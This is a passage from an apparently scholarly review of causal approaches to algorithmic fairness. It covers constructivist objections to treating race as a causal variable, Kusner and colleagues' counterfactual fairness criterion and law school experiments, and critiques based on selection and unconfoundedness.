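To ensure overlap, Rahmattalabi and Xiang also dropped the 21 per cent of the data in which a combination of categories contained drivers of only one race. They assume that officers perceived each driver's race as the records list it, and that differences in skin tone within a racial group had no effect. Because they adjust for district, their estimates exclude any tendency to treat everyone in a mostly Black district more harshly. Whether that tendency should count as an effect of race depends on what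 race is.

### If social position is part of race

Many scholars think that racial categories come from history, including slavery, immigration law and segregated housing, rather than from biology. Mossé and colleagues distinguish two versions of this view, called social constructionism or constructivism. In the "thin" version, a person's race consists of their appearance and ancestry, to which society has attached consequences. In the "thick" version, race also includes social facts about the person, such as their neighbourhood, their school or the associations of their name. The constructivist objection to causal definitions of discrimination depends on the thick version.

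Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, base the objection on the difference between causing something and being part of what it is. August, for example, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere, not a cause of it. They argue that belief in the Pope's infallibility is likewise part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than a cause or effect of it. Many individual Catholics reject the belief, but it is odd to ask for the effect of being Catholic with papal infallibility, Sunday Mass and the resurrection all held constant, because it isn't clear what "Catholic" would still mean.

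Structural causal models require modularity, which means that we can change one variable without directly changing the others or the mechanisms that link them. In the loan model, for example, we could set A to 1 and leave the rule for approving loans as it was. But if someone's neighbourhood is part of their race, we can't change their race without directly changing their neighbourhood too. The objection is that these models can't represent racial discrimination, because discrimination requires race to cause worse treatment, only modular variables can be causes in these models, and race isn't modular.

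Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also object on moral grounds to a variable that stands for sex or race "on its own". They imagine an admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the distinctive wrong of sex or race discrimination, because sex and race, unlike earlobes, affect how other people treat you in many areas of life. A model that reduces sex and race to bare traits leaves out what makes acting on them so objectionable.

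Studying perceived race instead of race doesn't obviously help, since an officer who perceives someone as black perceives more than a skin tone. In later work, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common practice of equating the effect of race with the effect of perceived race. Mossé and colleagues agree that perceptions of race are closely linked to perceptions of names and schools, so Greiner and Rubin's proposal moves the problem from race to perceived race without solving it.

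Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion by elimination in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they think it arguably can't be varied separately from the fight against injustice that gives the concept its use. That leaves the theory that race is a biological trait, which they consider scientifically outdated.

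The elimination is too quick. A constructivist can ask what a recruiter would do with a different name on the page, and the recruiter's answer doesn't depend on any theory of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart also wrongly describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same. It lets the effects of the attribute change too, as the applicant's credit score did in the loan model. They have a stronger objection when they ask how anyone knows which features would change.

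### A dismissal and a pair of skirts

The US Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County* is a good test of the objection. The court had to decide whether an employer who fired a gay man for his sexual orientation had discriminated because of sex. It used a causal test in which judges "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". According to Mossé and colleagues, the majority and the dissenters imagined changing the employee's sex in different ways.

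| What stays fixed | The woman in the comparison | Would the employer dismiss her? |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to men (majority) | A woman attracted to men | No |
| Attraction to one's own sex (dissent) | A woman attracted to women | Yes |

Sex made the difference in the majority's comparison but not in the dissenters'. Changing the sex of a man who is attracted to men must also change either the sex he is attracted to or whether the attraction is to his own sex, so no comparison can hold both fixed. The test of changing one thing at a time therefore has no single answer here, even with better data.

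Mossé and colleagues give a second example, in which a man and a woman with similar résumés go to the same job interviews, both wearing skirts and make-up. The study nominally holds everything but gender fixed. But an employer who turns away the man may be reacting to a man in a skirt, and might have hired him if he had worn an ordinary suit. If norms about clothing are part of gender, the clothes should change along with the applicant.

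The objection shows that "the effect of sex, everything else equal" needs explaining, but not that causal questions about sex are meaningless. Each row of the table describes a definite comparison with a definite answer, and so does each choice of clothes. The reason for treating one of these comparisons as the measure of discrimination has to come from outside the causal model.

Kohler-Hausmann would accept the need for such a reason, but she also argues that no causal comparison can detect discrimination. She regards "discrimination" as a word that both describes and condemns, so using it properly requires an account of the social category and a moral theory of fair treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggest drawing diagrams of what constitutes a category. These could improve arguments about which comparison matters, but a court that wants to know whether a lender refused more people because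 of their perceived race would still need an estimate of how the lender would have acted if it had perceived their race differently.

### Names, schools and shades of red

Sen and Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks". Race has many elements, including names, dialects and neighbourhoods, and a researcher can change one that is relevant to the question. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the elements don't keep their meaning when separated. If race's effects depend on how its elements fit together, changing one may alter the effects of the others. Her objection is a reason not to add up the effects of separate elements to get a total effect of race. It has less force against a researcher who only wants to know what a lender does when the name changes.

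Weinberger (2022) treats names and similar features as signals of race rather than parts of it, so an experimenter can change them separately. Mossé and colleagues reply that he would have to say the same about schools, social class and everything else the thick view counts as part of race, which amounts to adopting the thin view. This is a problem for thick constructivists, but not for anyone who already accepted the thin view.

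Mossé and colleagues want to hold the thick view and still use causal models. Their example is a bird that pecks at anything red. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson, or because it was red. Putting both variables in one model would break modularity, since nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. So they use a detailed model with shades, a simpler one with broad colours, and a rule that translates shades into colours, with crimson and scarlet counting as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue.

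The simpler model is a faithful summary if changing the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. This property is called causal consistency. It holds for the bird because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on its pecking.

They propose that race is related to names, schools and neighbourhoods roughly as red is related to crimson. On this view, changing a person's race means changing enough of those details to change the race they add up to. The change in the details and the change in race are the same change described at two levels, so modularity has to hold only within each model.

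This is the best available answer to the claim that causal models can't represent a socially constructed attribute. However, it has a demanding condition, which is that all the detailed changes that count as the same change of race in the simpler model must have the same effect. Suppose that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé lowers the rate of interview offers by 3 percentage points, while changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, lowers it by 9. (The numbers are invented.) The simpler model treats both as changes of race, but their effects differ, so "the effect of race" has no single value. Mossé and colleagues allow the condition to hold only approximately, and treat it as largely an empirical question whether race groups these details in a useful way. They also accept that deciding how closely the condition must hold is partly a moral judgement.

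In work from 2024 that Mossé and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Alexander Tolbert doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough. He also argues that race and social class are so closely linked that overlap may fail. A résumé that lists a mostly white school under the name Jamal may describe hardly anybody. Mossé and colleagues answer that an auditor can still have good reason to care how employers treat the few people it does describe. But the result applies to those few people, so a small gap is weak evidence that employers treat most black applicants fairly.

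## Counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it

Kusner and colleagues use a structural causal model to determine what else would change if an attribute such as a person's race were different. Their criterion, published in 2017, requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute and all its effects change.

### The definition

Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive had their protected attribute been a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every group a,

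P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a), for every y and every other group a′

Here a is the person's actual group and x is their actual record. The left side is the person's actual distribution of predictions, and the right side is the distribution the same person would face in group a′. The equation must hold for every prediction y, so the whole distributions must match, not just their averages. Any randomness comes from the background factors U, which the record may not fully determine, or from chance in the predictor itself.

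Both sides condition on the person's actual record and group, even the right side, where we imagine a different group. Pearl's first step, abduction, uses that record and group to infer the person's background factors. Conditioning on the record doesn't hold it at x in the imagined world. In the earlier loan model, X = 600 + 40A + U, the applicant who scored 610 would have scored 650 in the other group.

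To apply the definition to the loan officer with changeable moods, we replace Ŷ with her decision D. She would approve this applicant with probability 10 per cent as a member of group 0 and 70 per cent as a member of group 1, so her decisions are not counterfactually fair. Neither probability is conditional on the fact that she refused the application. A textbook by Pearl and two co-authors gives a measure that adds the actual decision to the evidence, which suits the study of an existing decision-maker. Kusner and colleagues leave the decision out because they want to design a predictor, and a prediction that hasn't been made yet can't be evidence about an applicant.

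Matching distributions is a weaker requirement than giving the person the same prediction in both worlds. A lender who decides by coin toss is counterfactually fair because every applicant has an even chance in either group, even though two separate tosses might come out differently. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, P(Ŷ(a) = Ŷ(a′) | X = x, A = a) = 1, but preferred the original. The coin example also shows that the criterion doesn't require accuracy. Silva (2024), one of Kusner's three coauthors, repeats this point in a reply to critics, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

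### The same person or the same file

The simplest alternative is "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving the protected attribute out of the predictor. This doesn't work in the loan model because the credit score already includes the 40 points that come from belonging to group 1.

Another rival compares people from different groups who have the same record. Kusner and colleagues show how far this can diverge from their criterion with a one-line model and a predictor that uses only the background factor:

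X = A + U and Ŷ = λU, with λ ≠ 0

Among people with the record x, those in group a have U = x − a and those in group a′ have U = x − a′. Their predictions are λ(x − a) and λ(x − a′), so the average effect of being in group a′ instead of group a, at a fixed record, is λ(a − a′), which isn't zero. But changing a person's group counterfactually leaves their U the same, so the counterfactual difference in their prediction is λU − λU = 0.

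In the loan model, an applicant from group 0 with U = 40 and an applicant from group 1 with U = 0 both have a score of 640. A lender who ranks people by U prefers the first. An auditor who compared applicants with equal scores would report discrimination against group 1, even though no applicant's prediction depends on their group. This happens because the auditor has adjusted for the score, a post-treatment variable that is partly an effect of group membership.

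Supporters of the criterion want this result, because the applicant from group 0 reached 640 without the 40 points. Silva makes the same argument about two law school candidates with equal grades, one of whom has a disability that halves the time she can study. If the predictor is a positively weighted sum of the grades each candidate would have with and without the disability, and the disability never raises anyone's grades, the disabled candidate ranks at least as high as the other. Someone who thinks equal grades should always count equally will reject the criterion for this reason.

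### How dropping race can create unfairness

Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer who wants to predict each driver's accident claims, Y. An unrecorded tendency to drive aggressively, U, raises claims and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If X is the strength of a driver's preference for red, a linear version of the story is

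X = αA + βU

Y = γU

If the insurer drops race and fits a regression of Y on X alone, the coefficient on X is

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U)

where v_A and v_U are the variances of A and U. The prediction then moves by λα when A goes from 0 to 1. With the invented values α = 2, β = 1, γ = 100 dollars, v_U = 1 and two groups of equal size (so that v_A = ¼), λ is 50. The insurer expects 100 dollars more in claims from a driver in group 1 than it would from the same driver in group 0.

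If the insurer uses both X and A, the regression gives X the coefficient γ/β = 100 and A the coefficient −αγ/β = −200. The prediction is

100X − 200A = 100(2A + U) − 200A = 100U

and race cancels out. The insurer has to know a driver's race in order to subtract its effect on the choice of car. By dropping race, it would introduce a racial difference into its predictions when there is none in accidents.

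Including race works for the insurer because race has no effect on claims, but it is not a general remedy. In another of their examples, a city predicts arrests from each resident's neighbourhood and race. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there, so Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and A reproduces this equation exactly, and its prediction changes by θα when race changes, so the city has to deliberately remove the effect of race.

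### Variables that the attribute doesn't cause

A lemma in the 2017 paper states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of A, meaning variables other than A that A does not cause, directly or through other variables.

To prove it, we take such a variable W and compute its value for one person under A = a and under A = a′.

1. Abduction uses the same evidence, X = x and A = a, in both cases, so it gives the same distribution for U.
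2. Action replaces the equation for A and leaves all the others alone.
3. Prediction computes W from its own equation and those of its causes. A appears in none of them, because otherwise it would be a cause of W. Each value of U therefore gives the same W in both cases.

So W has the same distribution under a and a′. The same argument applies to any set of non-descendants jointly, and to any function of them. The background factors U are non-descendants by definition, so every function of U is counterfactually fair.

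The converse is false because the insurer's fair predictor uses both race and an effect of race, combined so that the influence of race cancels out.

Causes of the protected attribute are also non-descendants of it. If race is protected but the mother's race is not, a predictor can use the mother's race and still be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues thought an analyst should normally protect the mother's race too. Some later authors read this advice as part of the definition, but Silva says it never was, and that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement that comes before the definition.

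### The learning algorithm and its assumptions

The algorithm, FairLearning, needs training data with each person's group, record and outcome, and a causal model that someone has already built.

1. For each person, draw several values of U from the distribution that the model gives for someone with that record and group.
2. Replace the person's row in the data with several copies, one for each drawn value.
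3. Fit a predictor of Y to the enlarged data, allowing it to use only U and any recorded variables that A doesn't cause.
4. For a new applicant, infer the distribution of U from their record and group, and report the average prediction over that distribution.

Steps 1 and 4 require group membership to infer U, so an organisation that refuses to record race normally can't run the algorithm. The lemma covers the function of U fitted in step 3. The average reported in step 4 also depends on the applicant's file, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that this average stays the same in the other group unless the file determines U exactly.

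Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | What the predictor uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which recorded variables A doesn't cause | Those variables only |
| 2 | Unrecorded factors that influence the recorded variables, with some randomness | An estimate of those factors |
| 3 | An equation that fully determines each recorded variable, for example a function of its causes plus an error term | The error terms, found by subtraction |

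Level 1 is the safest but often leaves nothing to use, because race and sex may affect nearly everything on file. Level 3 extracts the most information. In the loan model, it means calculating U = X − 600 − 40A for every applicant. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions such as this uniform 40-point effect generally cannot be falsified, even with experiments on every variable.

Later work has weakened the Level 3 assumption without making it testable. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study repeated decisions, such as whether a patient at risk of misusing opioids gets a counsellor's call or an automated one each week. Their method assumes only that a higher value of the background factor always means a higher value of the recorded variable. A person at the 70th percentile of their own group would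 therefore also be at the 70th percentile of the other group, other things being equal. Changing the group need not shift everyone by the same amount, so Group 1 membership could add 60 points at the top of the range and 20 at the bottom. But an experiment would show only the distribution of scores in each group, not whether individuals keep their rank.

### Is it just demographic parity?

If the background factors are independent of group and can be determined from the file, a predictor that uses only those factors satisfies demographic parity, because its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the converse also holds. They take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, define its output as the latent variable, and predict with that variable. They count the result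 as counterfactually fair because the new "background factor" is independent of group.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it one. In his counterexample, each person has two potential scores, X(0) and X(1), which are normally distributed across the population with correlation ρ. The predictor is the person's actual score, standardised within their own group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

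Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups. But suppose ρ is 0.5, and take someone who is one standard deviation above the mean of group 0. In group 1, that person would on average be half a standard deviation above the mean, but might be well above or below that level, so the prediction would usually change. It is certain to stay the same only if ρ = 1, and ρ cannot be estimated from any data because nobody has both scores.

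Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result applies when the analyst may choose the causal model freely. If the model must describe real applicants, the analyst can't choose it freely, so Silva is right that the two criteria differ. Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods beat the three original levels on law school data and other datasets. However, their version of Level 1 only omits the protected attributes, which is the unawareness approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

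The direction that does hold means that a college following the standard recipe, with talent independent of group, will predict the same average success for both groups, even if the groups' actual results differ.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and college grade-point average (GPA). They thought that race and sex affect both LSAT scores and GPA, which left no usable features for Level 1.

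For Level 2 they assumed a latent variable called knowledge, which follows the same standard normal distribution whatever a student's race and sex. In this model, knowledge, race and sex influence GPA, LSAT and first-year grade. They estimated each student's knowledge from the observed data and used it to predict the grade. For Level 3 they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone. They then used the residuals, the differences between each student's actual and predicted scores, to predict the first-year grade.

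The table shows each predictor's root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of its mistakes, on the fifth of the data they held back.

| Predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| Level 2, estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3, residuals | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors are about 5 to 6 per cent larger than those of the predictor that uses all features. Level 3 has slightly smaller errors than Level 2, as expected from its stronger assumptions.

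To check whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data, used it to generate students with their original race and sex and again with race or sex changed, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. The predictor that used all features gave different distributions when they changed race, but nearly the same ones when they changed sex. Leaving out race and sex reduced the differences but did not remove them. Changing sex made little difference because sex had almost no effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model.

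This check assumes that the model is correct, so it cannot test the model. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally evaluate causal methods on simulated data that obey the methods' assumptions, to see how the methods perform with limited samples. That is a fair defence of an experiment on an algorithm, but the experiment provides no evidence that knowledge is unrelated to race among real law students. The survey covers only people who had already got into law school, and this selection could itself create a relation between knowledge and race.

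### What the criterion costs in accuracy

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They assume that A and U are independent and that, within each group, every record corresponds to exactly one value of U. Each person then has one record in each world, x₀ as a member of group 0 and x₁ as a member of group 1. If f is the most accurate predictor without any fairness requirement, the most accurate counterfactually fair one is

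Ŷ = P(A = 0) · f(x₀, 0) + P(A = 1) · f(x₁, 1)

A person gets the same average whichever group they actually belong to. For a numerical outcome, the mean squared error rises by

Var(A) · E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

Requiring counterfactual fairness increases prediction error by an amount that depends on how much the outcome differs between groups among people with the same background factors. For the car insurer the increase is zero, because claims depend only on U. If belonging to group 1 itself raised a driver's claims by 100 dollars, the best fair predictor would add 50 dollars for everybody. Its predictions would be 50 dollars too low for the half of drivers in group 1 and 50 dollars too high for the other half. This would add 50² = 2,500 to the mean squared error, which matches the formula's ¼ × 100².

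Experiments confirm that the loss from requiring counterfactual fairness varies a great deal between datasets. In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025) compared linear predictors on the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, and on artificial data.

| Predictor | Mean squared error, law school | Mean squared error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
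| No fairness requirement | 0.758 | 0.377 |
| Background factors only | 0.829 | 1.112 |
| Average of the person's two records | 0.827 | 0.832 |
| Zhou and colleagues' weighted average | 0.828 | 0.826 |

For the law school data, the root mean squared error is about 0.87 without the fairness requirement and 0.91 with it, close to the 2017 results, and the choice of fair method hardly matters. In the artificial data, the requirement more than doubles the mean squared error, and predicting from background factors alone is much worse than the alternatives. This last difference probably arises because the models are linear. Under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, their weighted average equals E[Y | U], which a flexible enough predictor could learn from U alone.

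Guldogan and colleagues also tried keeping the accurate but unfair prediction and making only the interval around it counterfactually fair. For each candidate grade, their method combines the prediction errors for the student's two records, so it produces the same interval in both worlds. On the law school data, the average length of intervals that contain the true grade about 90 per cent of the time grew from 2.85 to 3.11. Retraining a fair predictor gave slightly shorter intervals, of about 2.96, so the new method's main advantage is that it requires no retraining.

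A predictor can also use more of the record than an estimate of ability. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) treats everything except ability as noise, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, that would be redrawn in the imagined world. The criterion then amounts to demographic parity among people of equal ability. The paper's best fair predictor first ranks a student's ordinary prediction among those for students of the same group and ability. It then finds the prediction at that rank in every group, among students of that ability, and averages these predictions over the groups.

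On the law school data, with ability estimated by the 2017 method, this predictor had an error 5.4 per cent above that of the unconstrained model and left 0.9 per cent of the original unfairness, on their measure. Predicting from ability alone raised the error by 8.6 per cent and left 0.15 per cent of the unfairness. These results depend heavily on how ability is estimated. When they estimated it with a neural network, their predictor lost only 0.2 per cent in accuracy but left a fifth of the unfairness.

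Generali Lince and colleagues also proved that when such a predictor is learned from data, its remaining unfairness and additional error both shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size, so halving them takes about eight times as much data. No method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in the worst case. An organisation willing to tolerate some unfairness can lower the accuracy cost by mixing the fair and unfair predictions. In theory, an equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and a quarter of the accuracy cost.

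### Influence that some people consider legitimate

Nilforoshan and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as aiming to limit all direct and indirect effects of the protected attribute. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, thinks this goes too far. His example is a transport department that tests people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates from the results, and uses the predictions to decide who gets a licence. Severe visual impairment is a disability, and therefore a protected attribute, but it also makes people worse drivers. The department's prediction for a visually impaired person would be different if that person could see well, so it isn't counterfactually fair. But hardly anyone would think it unfair to take driving ability into account.

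Beigang proposes that the attribute's effect on the prediction should be no larger than its effect on the outcome. This permits the department's prediction, as long as it doesn't exaggerate the effect of the impairment. It would also permit predictions that Kusner and colleagues want to rule out. They describe a loan applicant who is unemployed because a prejudiced employer turned her down, and who is more likely to default as a result. Her race or sex has a real effect on default, so Beigang's rule lets the bank count all of that effect against her. Under counterfactual fairness, even a perfect forecast of default would be unfair to use.

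Silva considers a similar difficulty more fundamental than the technical disputes. A business owner whose customers are prejudiced is more likely to fail, and a fair prediction doesn't change that, so the loan could leave her in debt. He suggests that a lender could use ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair ones to rank the rest. He also thinks society should bear more of the cost of failure, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks. These are reasons to lend to her, but a counterfactually fair prediction still isn't an estimate of her actual risk. A bank that used such predictions to set interest rates would charge some borrowers too little for their risk and others too much.

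The attribute affects the driver's outcome through poor eyesight and the loan applicant's through an employer's prejudice. A rule based only on the size of the effect can't distinguish the two cases. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) forbids the attribute's influence only along causal paths that the analyst judges unfair. In *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023) note that counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every path is forbidden.

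## Whether counterfactual fairness rests on a believable unconfoundedness assumption

Analysts need to know what a person's record would have been in the other group, whether they forbid every causal path or only some. They usually find out by comparing the groups, which works only if the groups don't differ for other reasons. While discussing why group measures conflict, Kusner and colleagues assume in a parenthesis that the protected attribute and the outcome are unconfounded, "as expected for demographic attributes".

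### From independent background factors to a randomised trial

In a structural causal model, the record that a person would have as a member of group a is X(a) = f(a, U), where U stands for the person's background factors. Analysts usually add two assumptions. The background factors of different variables are independent of one another, and the protected attribute shares no cause with any other variable. Together these make A independent of U. Since a is a fixed value, X(a) differs between people only because U does, and so

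X(a) ⊥ A, for a = 0 and a = 1

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) report that almost all the models they found in the literature on counterfactuals and fairness make both assumptions, explicitly or implicitly.

The result is attribute unconfoundedness with the record as the outcome and no variables left to adjust for. An auditor of loan decisions can compare applicants with equal incomes and credit histories, but someone studying how group membership changes incomes and credit histories can't, because those are the effects being studied. The 40-point estimate in the loan model relied on the same assumption.

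It then follows by consistency that, if the members of group 0 had belonged to group 1, their records would have had the same distribution as those of group 1's actual members. Random assignment of patients to treatments justifies this kind of inference in a medical trial, but group membership is not randomly assigned in the law school case.

### What this implies about law school applicants

Applied to sex, the assumption is that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, their college grades and entrance exam scores would look like those of the women who applied. This requires that they would all still have gone to college and sat the exam. Fawkes and colleagues find this hard to believe if society discourages women from careers in law. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone had they been born female, so they would have no college grades to compare.

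The same paper is the source of the law school candidate whose disability halves her study time. Silva used this example to defend counterfactual fairness, but the paper uses it to illustrate the opposite point. Someone who manages to apply despite such a disability is probably exceptional. Yet under unconfoundedness, she and other applicants with the disability would look like average applicants if they didn't have it. For example, suppose there are three levels of talent, each making up a third of people both with and without the disability, and only people who score at least 150 apply.

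| Talent | Score without the disability | Score with the disability |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 140 | 130 |
| Middle | 150 | 140 |
| High | 160 | 150 |

Applicants without the disability have middle or high talent and average a score of 155. Applicants with the disability all have high talent and score 150. An analyst who sees only applicants, and assumes that talent is unrelated to the disability, will conclude that the disability lowers scores by 5 points and that these applicants would have averaged 155 without it. In fact it lowers scores by 10 points, and each of them would have scored 160.

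Silva's predictor would rank a candidate with the disability above another with the same score, even with the analyst's mistaken model, but the model gives her only half the credit she deserves. His argument defends the definition but doesn't make an estimate from selected data reliable, and he agrees that selection is an extremely important problem.

### When the assumption survives selection

To work out when selection does damage, Fawkes and colleagues start from the whole population of a country and take sex at birth as the protected attribute. Which sex a child is born with is close to random, so X(a) ⊥ A is a reasonable approximation there. People who never went to college simply have a blank where the grade would be. Let S = 1 for people who end up in the dataset. A model with independent background factors can produce the right counterfactuals for these people if and only if

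X(a) ⊥ A | S = 1, for a = 0 and a = 1

This resembles subset ignorability in the study of prosecutors, which restricted the assumption to people whom the police had arrested. Fawkes and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a condition on how people get into the data. For every record x that occurs in group a,

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

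where S(a) is whether the person would be in the dataset as a member of group a. If women apply to law school half as often as men, every man's chance of applying would have to be exactly half as large had he been born female, whether his grades are excellent or poor. The example of the disability violates this. People with the disability apply half as often as people without it, but acquiring it would not stop anyone with high talent from applying and would stop everyone with middle talent.

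A dataset can meet the condition in three ways. It can cover everyone, as a census does. It can be a random sample, or at least one in which selection doesn't link the attribute and the record. Or the effects on selection can cancel out exactly. Researchers usually rule out exact cancellation by assuming "faithfulness", which means variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. Law school applicants are neither a census nor a random sample, and nobody has given a reason to expect the effects to cancel. Kusner and colleagues' survey adds a second filter, admission to law school.

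### A test, and its result for the Adult dataset

A probability can't be greater than 1, so the condition on selection implies an upper limit that an analyst can check:

P(S = 1 | X = x, A = a) ≤ P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side depends only on each group's share of the dataset and of the population. If some type of person in group a has a probability of being in the data that is higher than the right-hand side, no model with independent background factors can have the correct counterfactuals.

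Fawkes and colleagues applied the test to Adult, a dataset of incomes drawn from US census records that researchers often use to try out fairness methods. Women enter the dataset at about 0.48 times the rate of men, so the test limits any woman's probability of being included to 0.48. But entry follows fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than 100 dollars a year, and any woman in the census who meets them has a probability of 1. To satisfy the condition, her probability of being included had she been born male would have to be about 2.1, which is impossible.

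The same argument applies to any dataset with a fixed entry rule that admits one group more often than the other. It depends on sex being as good as randomly assigned in the whole population, but an analyst who rejects that premise has even less reason to believe in unconfoundedness.

For the law school data the limit is 0.753, and for a German credit dataset it is 0.421. No known entry rule makes inclusion in those data certain, so an analyst would need evidence that some type of woman has more than a 75 per cent chance of applying to law school. Failing to find such a type would not be evidence that the assumption holds.

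A correct causal model still exists when the test fails, but its background factors depend on the protected attribute, and the selected data don't determine how. Fawkes and colleagues considered whether the usual model's counterfactuals might make sense under another interpretation. The counterfactuals might describe people who would have been in the dataset whatever their sex, but nobody can identify those people. They might instead describe applicants whose sex changed at the moment of application, but by then the grades and exam scores are fixed, so the right comparison would change only the sex recorded on the form.

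### Race is doubtful before any selection

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of this analysis because they don't think X(a) ⊥ A holds for race in any population. In the United States and many other Western countries, a child's race is correlated with their parents' education, wealth and neighbourhood, which affect nearly everything that a lender or law school later records. If these factors are separate from race, they are confounders. If they are part of race, as thick constructivists think, there is no confounding to remove, but it is unclear what imagining a change of race involves.

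Protecting the mother's race as well, as Kusner and colleagues advise, only moves the problem back a generation, because her race is correlated with the circumstances she was born into. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) ask a similar question about what it would mean for Bob, an imaginary black defendant, to be white. He could be the child of white parents, or his parents could themselves have been born to white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same mostly black neighbourhood. They leave the question open and assume that the protected attribute has no confounders, because other variables in a model don't typically cause it. This is a weak reason in the case of race, because parental wealth may be missing from the model and still be linked to both race and grades.

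An analyst who leaves the causes of race unprotected could instead treat the parents' income and neighbourhood as ordinary covariates and assume unconfoundedness only among people who match on them. That assumption is more believable, but the data have to include those covariates, and the law school model used only race, sex, grades and exam scores. The analyst would also have to accept that a counterfactually fair predictor could favour children from richer families, since the child's race doesn't cause the parents' income and the predictor could therefore use it freely.

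### Why the criterion implies demographic parity under unconfoundedness

Suppose that a predictor uses the record and the group, that it is counterfactually fair, and that X(a) ⊥ A holds. Then for any two groups a and a′:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a)

= P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a)

= P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a′)

= P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

The first and last lines use consistency. The second uses counterfactual fairness, averaged over the records in group a, and the third uses unconfoundedness. The result is demographic parity. Fawkes and colleagues proved that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under a model with independent background factors satisfies demographic parity on the data that the model fits. Rosenblatt and Witter later independently proved nearly the same result.

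If selection has broken unconfoundedness, the proof still holds within the model, but the model's counterfactuals are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the analyst has then achieved only demographic parity. They also show that truly fair predictors are guaranteed to satisfy parity only if unconfoundedness still holds after selection. In the disability example, a college that could see talent directly and used only talent would be counterfactually fair. It would violate parity, however, because all the applicants with the disability would get the highest prediction, compared with half of the others. Forcing the college to satisfy parity would penalise the applicants with the disability, who had overcome the most.

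Where unconfoundedness holds, a gap between the groups is evidence against counterfactual fairness. In 1973, the graduate school at Berkeley admitted about 44.2 per cent of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6 per cent of 4,321 female applicants. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case if there is no confounding, so on that assumption a gap this large rules out counterfactual fairness. However, they set aside the question of who applied. If women needed more determination than men to apply, the comparison has the same flaw as the one between law school applicants.

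An analyst can also test whether the estimated background factors differ between groups. Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt Kusner and colleagues' law school models and compared four groups defined by race and sex, using the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the ranks of values across groups. The estimated "knowledge" from the Level 2 model showed no sign of differing between groups (p = 0.95). The Level 3 model's error terms did differ, with p = 0.013 for college grades and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the entrance exam. So the Level 3 error terms were not independent of race and sex, although the model requires them to be.

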